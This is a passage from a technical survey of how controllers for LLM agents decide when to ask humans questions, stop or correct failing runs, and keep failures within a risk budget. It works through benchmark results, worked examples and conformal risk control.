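The two-agent system asked questions on 69% of tasks. On the rest, it solved 76.9% and the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6%, a difference of one task. These figures imply that on the tasks where the system did ask, success rose from about 44% to 66%. The gain seems to come from the questions and not from having a second agent. The results also show that the system's uncertainty has discrimination, since it asked about the tasks that the agent was more likely to fail without help. They don't show that the uncertainty is well calibrated, as Edwards and Schuster describe it, because the comparison doesn't involve any stated probabilities.

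Asking more questions didn't lead to better results. Kimi K2.6, an open model, also solved 69.4% of tasks with two agents, but it asked on 87% of them and averaged 8.7 questions per task. Claude averaged 3.1 on the tasks where it asked. Claude's two-agent system asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle parts of the run, while the single agent asked 44% late, when it had already done much of the work.

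Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench, a harder test, by introducing three to five gaps into each of 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks, such as a missing value, an ambiguous term or two conflicting instructions. The agent must resolve every gap to pass, and it can't find the answers by searching. A language model plays the human. It gives the missing information if a question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts and the quality of its questions.

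| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
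| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in success partly reflects the strict pass rule. An agent that resolves each gap with 61% probability, independently of the others, would resolve all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. But the agents also missed many gaps, and in most cases roughly half or more of their questions were irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues define a score called Ask-F1 as the harmonic mean of the last two columns. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps gets only 14.5%, because 8% of its questions are relevant. The score discourages needless questions, but it may not match a user's priorities. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude (35.6% against 29.9%), although Claude solved more tasks. For the refund agent, missing a gap might cost $50 and an irrelevant question $1, so the shop would want a score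 that gives missed gaps much more weight.

Instructions can make a large difference, but the effect depends on the agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench on commercial coding tools from spring 2026. Telling Codex, running GPT-5.5, that it must ask or fail the task raised its success rate from 7% to 53% and its average number of questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7. The same approach raised the success rate of Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, from 3% to only 12%. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. Since every HiL-Bench task has gaps, the test can't measure how often such instructions would make an agent interrupt users whose requests are already clear.

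*CLEAT* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help unnecessarily by including complete instructions as well as incomplete ones. Its trained agent asked for help on 85.6% of the incomplete instructions and made the right choice about whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases. Some other methods asked about as often when instructions were incomplete but were much less accurate overall, because they also asked when nothing was missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) had found that models struggled to tell complete coding instructions from incomplete ones, even though interaction improved performance on incomplete tasks by up to 74%. Training may help models ask better questions and solve more tasks. When Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a 32-billion-parameter model for asking well, it solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between coding and database work.

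### When the human is wrong, tired or busy

The simulated human in HiL-Bench always knows the answer. A real customer might misread the question and choose the wrong tablet 10% of the time. In the example with a 70% chance of the large tablet, asking would then reduce the risk of failure from 30% to 10% instead of to zero. The expected saving would fall from $15 to $10, and the information gain from 0.88 to 0.46 bits.

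If the agent is already 95% sure that the customer means the large tablet, the same question has no value, because the agent would return the large tablet whatever the answer. The question would still have an information gain of 0.12 bits. Even if the customer chose the small tablet, Bayes' rule would give a 68% chance that they wanted the large one. In practice, an agent that got such a surprising answer should ask the customer to confirm it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* makes a similar point about experts. Standard methods for learning to defer use the expert's answer unchanged, while the paper's method learns to correct it.

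Human error also weakens KnowNo's guarantee. Suppose the target is 85% success, the robot asks for help in 67% of scenarios, and the person answers 5% of those requests wrongly. Wrong answers could raise the failure rate by as much as 3.4 percentage points, so the guaranteed success rate drops to about 81.6%. The user could compensate by setting a higher target, but the robot would then ask more often.

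People's accuracy can change during the day as they get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers when deciding whether to defer, whereas an earlier method it discusses predicts accuracy from how much work the expert has done. The shop would need to check some of its employees' decisions to keep such a record, and it gets no new evidence about their accuracy when the agent doesn't ask them.

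For a handover, the earlier rule was to ask when the success estimate is below s − c/L, where s is the employee's chance of success, c is the cost of asking and L is the cost of a failure. With a cost of $5 per request and $50 per failure, the limits on the employee change the threshold as follows:

| Employee | Hand over below |
|---|---|
| Always right | 0.90 |
| Right 98% of the time | 0.88 |
| Right 98% of the time, but each request slightly lowers accuracy on later ones | 0.85 |
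| Tired, right 90% of the time | 0.80 |
| Right 98% of the time, with room only for cases where help saves at least $8 after costs | 0.72 |

In the third row, each request lowers the employee's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the next 30 cases. This adds 30 × 0.001 × $50 = $1.50 to the cost of asking, so the controller should ask less often even while the employee is fresh. In the last row, time is so short that asking about a case with a smaller saving would displace a more valuable one.

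Approval needs a different threshold, because a tired reviewer may approve whatever the agent proposes. If the reviewer catches a share d of bad actions and never blocks a good one, asking is worthwhile when the success estimate is below 1 − c/(dL). If a quick review costs $1, the threshold is 0.98 for a reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions and 0.80 for one who catches 10%, so most routine requests are not worth sending to the second reviewer. The shop can estimate d by occasionally adding a test request with a known error. If the reviewer approves everything, approval prevents no failures, and the controller has to block risky actions itself or hand the case to someone who will examine it from the start.

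## Stopping or correcting a run before it ends

If a run is going badly and nobody can take it over, the controller can end it or try to correct it. After a correction, such as undoing the last action or warning the agent, the run can still succeed, but the correction can also make things worse.

Suppose a coding agent has probability p of fixing a bug, a fix is worth $10, and the rest of the run would cost $1. Continuing is worth 10p − 1 dollars, so the controller should stop the run if p is below 0.10. If a faulty fix would also do $10 of damage, continuing is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) − 1 dollars, and the threshold rises to 0.55. But the developer can usually prevent that damage by letting the run finish and withholding a doubtful result. Stopping early gives better protection than withholding the result only if the agent can do harm during the run, as the refund agent can by filing a return.

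### How stopping rules work

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents FailFast, a stopping rule for coding agents limited to 100 steps. A small language model reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps, then estimates the chance that the run will fail. The model was trained on final outcomes and on the share of required tests that the unfinished code already passed. The training included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at the same stage, to teach the model differences that don't come from the task's difficulty.

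FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, when the estimates are noisy. After that, it ends the run once enough steps have had a high estimated risk. The developer chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, which is the share of would-be successes that the rule stops, and the threshold is the one that catches the most failing runs within that limit. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified at a target of 5%:

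| Agent | Failing runs stopped | Tokens saved | Tokens saved by counting steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 27.2% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

The monitor, trained only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, transferred fairly well to the other three agents once it had a new threshold for each. A step counter could achieve more than half of the saving.

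A developer with access to the agent's activations can try to stop runs much sooner. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a simple classifier after each of the first six rounds of a run. They tested three small models in WebShop and in TextCraft, a crafting game. A successful run has to pass all six checks, so false alarms can add up. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the six thresholds together, aiming to keep 90% of successful runs. The rule cut generated tokens by 24.7% to 60.2%, depending on the model and the environment.

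Using six checks instead of one helped most when the signal appeared late. For Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, the best single check saved 2.8% of tokens and the six together saved 24.7%. In ALFWorld, where successes were scarce, savings fell to 10.7% for one model at a 95% target and to 1–4% for a weaker one. The rule is designed to stop almost no runs when it has too few successes to set a safe threshold.

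Agents can also forecast the resources they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues asked five models after each turn to give a range for the tokens or other resources they still needed, or to declare the task impossible. In one illustration, an agent looking up where the author of *The Hobbit* studied uses 420 tokens on its first search, forecasts that it needs another 450–700, and actually needs 570. In the experiments, the range contained the true number at most about half the time for every model and environment, and most errors were underestimates.

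Ending a run the first time the model called the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. The models recognised failure late. In failed runs that had used 60% of their budget, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time. This is consistent with the overconfidence found late in other agents' runs.

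*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops runs early to make benchmarks cheaper. It uses the same kind of success and failure classifiers that Cao tested on unfamiliar agents. When either classifier is confident enough, the run ends and the prediction counts as the run's result. In one coding run, the agent made its only change, a correct one, at step 23 and spent another 22 steps testing it.

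On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval removed 26.0% of steps, and 95% of its predictions were right. Agents' measured success rates changed by 1.1 points on average. A live controller could use only part of that saving, because users still need the runs that are likely to succeed to finish. Stopping only the predicted failures removed 15.4% of steps. The average change in success rate also hides some of the errors that would affect individual users, because wrong predictions in opposite directions cancel out.

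| Stopping rule | Reported saving | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| FailFast | 14.6–20.4% of all tokens | About 5% of successful runs |
| Checks on activations | 24.7–60.2% of generated tokens | About 10% of successful runs |
| Budget forecasts | 28–64% of tokens in failed runs | 1.6–4.2 points of success |
| EarlyEval | 13–26% of steps | Measured success rates shift by about 1–2 points |

These savings are percentages of different totals. For example, if failed runs use half of all tokens, cutting their token use by 28–64% reduces total use by only 14–32%.

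### Cost saved and errors avoided

FailFast's reported percentages for Qwen3.6-27B imply the following results over its 500 test runs. The last column uses a looser target, which allows the rule to stop 25% of the runs that would have succeeded.

| | No stopping | 5% target | 25% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped | 0 | 67 | 194 |
| Tasks solved | 333 | 317 | 253 |
| Runs that finished and failed | 167 | 116 | 53 |
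| Tokens used | 100% | 79.6% | 51.0% |
| Tokens per solved task | 100% | 84% | 67% |

Stopping runs early made each solved task cheaper, but it always reduced the number of tasks solved. It also lowered the failure rate among finished runs, from 33% to 27% and then to 17%. Like abstaining, it reduces the number of both wrong and right results. A developer who mainly wants to avoid wrong results would often do better to let the run finish and then score it, since scores on finished runs tend to rank them more accurately than scores taken halfway.

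### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can predict failure well without detecting anything wrong in the current run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once.

Suppose each attempt's score is its task's success rate, regardless of what happens in the run, so attempts at the easy task get 0.9 and attempts at the hard task get 0.1. The 20 runs contain ten successes and ten failures, which form 100 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher score in 81 pairs, the scores tie in 18, and the failure has the higher score in 1. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.900. Within either task, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.500.

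The pooled AUROC, which compares runs from all tasks, is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC between tasks

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same agent. In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs qualify, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. With hundreds of tasks, w is close to zero. It was at most 0.068% in the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. At that share, if a monitor went from guessing to perfect accuracy at telling apart attempts at the same task, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

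They then compared real monitors with a "difficulty oracle", which scores a run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the task. The first five rows below come from about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama-3 models. EarlyEval's row comes from 67,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model.

| Predictor | What it has seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
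| Difficulty oracle | Nothing of the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour classifier | 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Behaviour classifier | 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour classifier | 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Behaviour classifier | 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| EarlyEval | Nothing of the run | Up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

Early monitors generally had a within-task AUROC between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.55. A rebuilt version of the method in *Automata from Agent Traces* scored 0.507 after one turn. Classifiers using the activations of two open models averaged 0.509 and 0.513. For one of those models, the test had enough data to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but it could have missed a weaker signal.

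The problem also occurs outside coding. On τ²-bench, which includes shop tasks like the refund agent's, scoring each attempt by the agent's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task gave a median pooled AUROC of 0.855.

The signal improved as runs went on. Among the Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement doesn't come from short runs dropping out. The signal worked better for weaker agents. In a collection of 17 models, the monitor reached 0.832 for the weakest and only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. With Qwen3-Coder, it stayed near chance even after 20 turns.

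These patterns may explain why FailFast does better than a step counter. It waits 20 steps, learns from test results partway through and compares runs of the same task during training. Ruan and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, whose failures may be easier to spot. But their main accuracy results pool all the tasks, so it is unclear how much of their early signal reflects the run itself rather than the difficulty of the task. Their savings would be real even if the signal reflected only difficulty, because runs of hard tasks mostly fail, but the controller could then save more by not starting those runs.

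### Choosing tasks under a fixed budget

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these two strategies by replaying recorded runs. The controller repeatedly chose an unsolved task, drew one of its recorded attempts at random and deducted the attempt's token use from the budget. The aim was to solve as many tasks as possible before the budget ran out.

One strategy ranked the tasks by success rate divided by average token use, taking the success rates from another model's attempts. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 53 tasks when it tried them in turn and 167 when it followed the ranking. A controller that knew the agent's true success rates would have solved 173.

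On 250 tasks attempted by another model, Laguna-XS.2, the controller could end a run after five turns if the Automata monitor predicted failure. Using the monitor alone solved 17–49 fewer tasks than choosing which tasks to attempt, and it did no better than trying them in turn. Adding the monitor to a good choice of tasks lowered the total by 0.6–4.2 tasks, which could be due to chance.

The choice of tasks matters more than stopping failing runs early. For example, if half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate, and each run costs $1, a $10 budget pays for ten runs. If tasks are picked at random, these runs solve five on average. A perfect monitor that stops every failing run halfway lowers the average cost to $0.75, so the budget pays for 13.3 runs, which solve 6.7 tasks. Running only easy tasks solves nine on average without a monitor. Adding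 the perfect monitor raises this to about 9.5, because few of these runs fail.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also simulated monitors of different quality on the Laguna runs. Stopping runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The requirement probably falls with a larger budget because the controller finishes the easy tasks and then uses more tokens on runs that fail. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2–10 million tokens, but it did at 25 million.

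The threshold of 0.84–0.93 applies when the goal is to solve the most tasks with a fixed number of tokens. A developer who attempts every task once and wants to spend less can still gain from a weaker monitor, as FailFast's savings show. The replay also tested stopping after five turns, when the signal is weakest.

Choosing tasks requires past attempts at the same tasks, preferably by a similar agent. Qwen3-Coder solved 46 tasks at 2 million tokens when the controller used success rates from the Llama models, compared with 53 when it started with no information and learned as it went. A shop also can't turn away customers with difficult requests, but it can send those requests to an employee or a stronger model from the start.

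### When a correction helps

Correcting a run can help the agent solve a task it would have failed, which stopping can't do. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), which found that interventions harmed agents with high success rates, tested two simple corrections. After each action, a small critic model estimates the probability that the run will fail. If it is above 0.6, the controller either rolls back the action and lets the agent try again, or keeps the action and warns the agent that it may lead to failure. A run has at most 15 actions and three corrections.

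The effect on the success rate is

change = p·r − (1 − p)·d

In this formula, p is the agent's failure rate without corrections, the recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that corrections rescue, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful runs that they break. The change is zero when p = d/(r + d), so corrections help only if the agent fails more often than that.

In a pilot by Vasudev and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time on 50 ALFWorld tasks. Corrections rescued 12% of the failing runs and broke 56% of the successful ones, so they would break even if the agent failed 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82% of the time. The agent failed more often than that, so corrections raised its success rate by 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

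The disruption rate was almost five times the recovery rate, yet the corrections rescued more runs than they broke. The percentages are consistent with three attempts at each task, which would give 134 failures, 16 of them rescued, and 16 successes, 9 of them broken. With only 16 successes, the disruption rate d is very uncertain. If the attempts were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 33% to 77%, which would put the break-even point between about 73% and 87%.

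The formula holds by arithmetic for the runs that supplied r and d, so it is useful only if a pilot predicts what happens on other runs. In the full ALFWorld test of 202 tasks, the agent's success rate without corrections was 5.8%. The better form of rollback raised it by 2.1 points, and the better form of warning raised it by 2.8 points (p = 0.014). The pilot correctly predicted an improvement but overestimated its size. The 2.8-point gain is uncertain because it was the best of four variants and the test could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more.

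The variants were rollback and warning, each with and without temperature scaling of the critic's estimates. This table shows each agent's success rate on its own, followed by the range across the four variants:

| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
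| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

On HotpotQA, even the better variants cut MiniMax's success rate by about 26 points. In one set of 100 HotpotQA runs with Qwen, the formula gives the opposite result from the pilot. The agent failed 42 tasks on its own. Corrections rescued 7 of those (r = 17%) and broke 11 of the 58 successes (d = 19%), so the break-even failure rate was 53%. The agent's failure rate was below that, at 42%, so corrections lowered its success rate by 4 points.

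A high failure rate isn't enough to justify corrections. Qwen failed 81% of its GAIA tasks, yet every correction variant made its results worse, although the size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 30 tasks. A team therefore has to measure r and d for its own agent and tasks. It should also run the agent twice without corrections, because outcomes are partly random and some failed tasks would succeed on a second run anyway.

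### Why an accurate critic did harm

The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on question-answering tasks that it hadn't seen in training. That figure pools runs from three agents on only 21 test tasks, so much of it could reflect differences in task difficulty and agent ability. Vasudev and colleagues don't report a within-task AUROC. The critic had no training runs from ALFWorld.

The critic's choice of when to trigger a rollback added little. On HotpotQA, Qwen succeeded 51% of the time when the critic triggered rollbacks and 49% when equally frequent rollbacks happened at random steps. A rule that only blocked corrections before step 5 gave 53%. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds for the critic, and the best gave 54%, below the 57% that Qwen achieved alone. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the original with 0.6 billion.

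Most of the damage came from interrupting agents that were already right. In every HotpotQA run where correction turned a success into a failure, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. For example, when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". After three corrections, it answered in Chinese characters instead of giving the English term. With MiniMax, repeated corrections often used up all the steps, and the share of runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

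Waiting doesn't always solve the problem. In ALFWorld, allowing only late corrections removed the gain for Qwen, with success rates of 4.3% for rollback and 5.8% for warnings. More detailed warnings had mixed effects. When the agent's own model explained what might be wrong, Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

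### Better corrections and a choice of finished attempts

Rollback and a generic warning are crude, and a better method could rescue more runs or break fewer. RestartSmart, the second part of Wang and colleagues' system, starts a new run when FailFast raises an alarm. It leaves out the old conversation because that conversation could lead the agent back to the same mistake. The agent can still inspect the code changes from the stopped run and choose whether to apply them.

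With FailFast's 25% target, RestartSmart raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the old changes raised it only to 66.8%. The reported percentages imply these counts:

| Method | Failing runs rescued | Successful runs broken | Break-even failure rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with old changes available | 33 of 167 | 7 of 333 | 10% | 43.8% |
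| Restart from scratch | 23 of 167 | 22 of 333 | 32% | 18.2% |

The agent's failure rate was 33.4%, so the gains from restarting from scratch barely offset the losses. Keeping the old changes helped mainly by protecting runs that FailFast had stopped by mistake. Having the controller wait until the agent had finished its current edits before taking the changes also reduced the share of wrongly stopped runs that were lost from 18.8% to 8.8%.

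Vasudev and colleagues argue that r and d depend mostly on the agent. The restart results show that the method of correction can also matter a great deal. But RestartSmart used more tokens to achieve its gain, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether using those tokens for more complete attempts would have worked better. RestartSmart's advantage over restarting from scratch was clear only for this agent and in the pooled results for all three agents they tested.

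They also tried SWE-PRM, an existing method in which a stronger model advises the agent during the run. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%. Both changes were borderline significant (p = 0.050 and 0.060), so they are only weak evidence that advice helps weaker agents and harms stronger ones.

Another option is to let the agent finish two attempts and pick the better one, which avoids disrupting either. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the most that correction and selection could each achieve on HotpotQA. They assumed a perfect critic that triggers rollbacks only in runs that would otherwise fail, and a perfect judge that selects between finished attempts.

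| Agent | Alone | Rollback with a perfect critic | Best of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

A perfect critic makes d zero, so the gain is p·r, the failure rate times the share of failing runs that rollback rescues. For Qwen, the gain was 7.7 points and the failure rate was 43%, so rollback rescued only 18% of failing runs. A better correction could raise that share, but better prediction can't.

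Selecting the better of two attempts could improve results more, but it requires two full runs, and no real judge always chooses correctly. When the two attempts had different outcomes, the critic chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, but these are too few cases to show whether it helps. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin's method for discarding weak attempts did better on science questions.

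The refund agent can't use selection, because it can't make two live attempts at the same return. The controller can still restart it safely if it has only looked up records so far, although the customer may have to answer some questions again.

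## Keeping failures within a risk budget

So far, thresholds have come from prices or trial runs. A shop may instead want to set a risk budget, which is a limit on failures chosen in advance, such as five failed refunds per 100 customers. It would also want some assurance that future runs will stay within that limit.

### What a budget can limit

In the earlier example of 1,000 refund runs, the controller let 600 through and 24 of those failed. Suppose the 600 runs contained 9,000 actions, and 30 of the actions did some harm, such as paying the wrong account or revealing a customer's address. The shop could budget for any of these quantities:

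| Budget | Calculation | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per run started | 24 / 1,000 | 2.4% |
| Failures among accepted runs | 24 / 600 | 4.0% |
| Harmful actions per action taken | 30 / 9,000 | 0.33% |
| Total loss at $50 per failure | 24 × $50 | $1,200 |

The choice between limiting failures per run started and failures per accepted run matters because a controller can always reduce the first by accepting fewer runs, even at random. Accepting fewer runs at random does not lower the failure rate among accepted runs. Harmful actions need a separate count, since a run can fail without causing harm or reveal someone's address and still succeed.

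The sum of the accepted runs' calibrated failure risks is the expected number of failures. Multiplying each risk by the cost of that failure before adding them gives the expected loss, so at the same risk, a $989.70 tablet uses more of the budget than a $20 cable.

The sum of the runs' failure probabilities gives only the average number of failures to expect. If it is 24 and the runs fail independently, the actual number will usually be between 15 and 33. A shop that wants at most 24 failures in 95% of months should keep the monthly sum to about 17 or less.

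Random errors in the estimates tend to cancel in the sum, but a consistent bias does not, and it may be concentrated where the controller makes its decisions. In the HotpotQA test by Lin and colleagues, the agent was overconfident by about 28 points at step 4, so 100 approvals at that step would lead to about 28 more failures than predicted, even if the estimates looked accurate across all steps.

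### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control avoids this problem by choosing the threshold from past outcomes instead of trusting the stated probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced the method for general prediction problems, and Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply it to whole agent runs. It has four steps:

1. Collect n finished runs with known outcomes, recorded without a controller interfering.
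2. Give each run a risk score, such as one minus the success estimate.
3. For each possible threshold, count the accepted failures, which are the failed runs that score at or below it.
4. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies the rule below, where α is the limit.

(accepted failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 past runs and a 5% limit, the rule allows four accepted failures, because (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. If the five lowest scores among the failed runs are 0.08, 0.13, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.31, the threshold can rise to just below 0.31. The controller accepts new runs that score below the threshold.

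Suppose the threshold were the highest one that accepts at most five failures among all 100 runs, the 99 old ones and the new one. If the new run is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of being an accepted failure is at most 5/100. The shop can't find this threshold because it doesn't know how the new run will end. The "+ 1" therefore counts the new run as an accepted failure, which is the worst case. This gives a threshold that is at least as strict, so the chance is still at most 5/100.

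Assuming the worst can make the rule too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control* constructs a case where the actual rate is almost 2/(n + 1) below the limit, which is two percentage points with 99 runs. The rule also can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1), because the left-hand side is never smaller than that. A 5% limit needs at least 19 past runs and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999.

### What the guarantee means

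The 5% is an average over new runs and over the sets of past runs the shop might have collected. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, distinguishes this average from the risk of the system in use, which can be higher.

The difference can be large with 99 calibration runs. If an agent fails 20% of the time and no two runs have the same score, the threshold's true rate of accepted failures is above 5% for about 44% of possible calibration sets and above 8% for about 9% of them. A shop that wants more certainty can allow one accepted failure in the calibration set instead of four. This keeps the true rate at or below 5% for about 96% of calibration sets, but the controller rejects many more runs.

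The guarantee assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Runs from before and after a change in the return policy are not exchangeable. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the method treats the whole run as one observation.

The guarantee also assumes that raising the threshold never reduces the loss on a run. This holds for failures per run started, since accepting more runs can only add failures, but not for the failure rate among accepted runs. If one of three accepted runs failed, accepting another that succeeded lowers that rate from 33% to 25%.

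The assumption also fails if stopping a run does harm. Suppose interrupting a half-finished exchange costs $40, and letting it finish costs nothing. The loss then falls from $40 to zero when the threshold rises far enough to accept the run. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two ways to restore the assumption:

- Replace each run's loss at a given threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This keeps the guarantee for small samples, but the exchange now costs $40 at every threshold, so the method may find no acceptable one.
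- Apply the same adjustment to the average loss over all runs. This inflates the losses less, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large sample.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves guarantees that don't require the loss to be monotonic. One application is selective classification, which aims to limit errors among accepted answers.

The basic guarantee holds even if the score is uncalibrated and doesn't separate successes from failures. Suppose the agent fails 20% of the time and accepted failures are limited to 5% of runs started. With a perfect ranking, the controller could accept 85% of runs, made up of all the successes and a few failures. With random scores, it could accept only about 25%. Both controllers meet the limit, but with random scores, customers whose runs are accepted still face a 20% failure rate, the same as without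 a controller. In KnowNo, the method for robots that ask for help, a poor score leads to more questions.

### One budget for the run or one for each step

A shop could also divide its budget among the steps. Splitting 5% equally over 50 steps allows each step a 0.1% chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, so the run stays within 5% even if the steps depend on each other.

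This needs a lot of data, because each step's threshold requires at least 999 labelled cases, and if there are only 999, none of the accepted ones can be failures. It can also be far too strict. If the steps failed independently, a 0.1% failure rate at each would give a 4.9% rate for the run, so little of the budget would go unused. If the same runs failed at every step, the rate for the run would be only 0.1%, and the split would be 50 times stricter than necessary. Mistakes in real runs tend to cluster, as they did in ALFWorld.

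Measuring how often pairs of steps fail together recovers only part of the waste. For two steps, the chance that at least one fails is exactly the sum of their failure rates minus the rate at which both fail. For three or more, Li shows that pairwise rates aren't enough to determine this chance. If each of three steps fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, the chance that at least one fails could be 73% or 96%, depending on how often all three fail together.

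Li tested the idea on a two-stage security system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Auditing failures of the whole chain directly gave a limit 13.7% tighter than splitting the budget when the audit was large enough, but splitting was better when the audit was too small. Combining separate audits of the two stages with a measure of their overlap gained only 0.6% on average.

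Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes the same comparison for controllers that block tool calls. Calibrating on the outcome of the whole run avoids dividing the budget by the number of steps. One way to do this is to score each past run by its highest risk at any check and accept a run only if its risk stays below the threshold at every check. The rule with 99 runs and four accepted failures then covers all 50 steps.

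A whole-run budget is therefore the better default for a shop that has records of complete runs. Splitting the budget among components is useful when they come from different suppliers and nobody can calibrate them together.

### Checking a run after every step

Repeated checks can stop too many good runs. If each of 50 independent checks wrongly stops 5% of the good runs that reach it, only about 8% of good runs finish. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that accounts for repeated checking. It starts at 1, and its average value over good runs never exceeds 1, whatever rule is used to choose when to check it.

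The controller raises an alarm when the value reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. By Ville's inequality, at most 5% of good runs can set off the alarm, however many checks there are. If more than 5% reached 20, stopping each of them at that moment would make the average value across all good runs greater than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

For example, suppose a warning appears at 40% of steps in failing runs and 10% of steps in good ones, independently at each step. A warning multiplies the value by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a step without one multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. If warnings appear at steps 1, 3 and 4 but not at step 2, the value starts at 1 and becomes 4, 2.7, 10.7 and 42.7, and the alarm sounds at step 4.

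Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, build such a test from the scores that a separate model gives to each step of a run. The scores depend on each other, so a classifier at each step estimates the probability of success, g, from all the scores so far. If π is the agent's overall success rate, the evidence against the run is

M = ((1 − g) / g) × (π / (1 − π))

For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, M reaches 20 when the success estimate falls to 1/6. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the estimate has to fall to 1/81, or about 1%. The weaker agent's threshold is so much lower because the test is designed to avoid stopping the few runs that will succeed.

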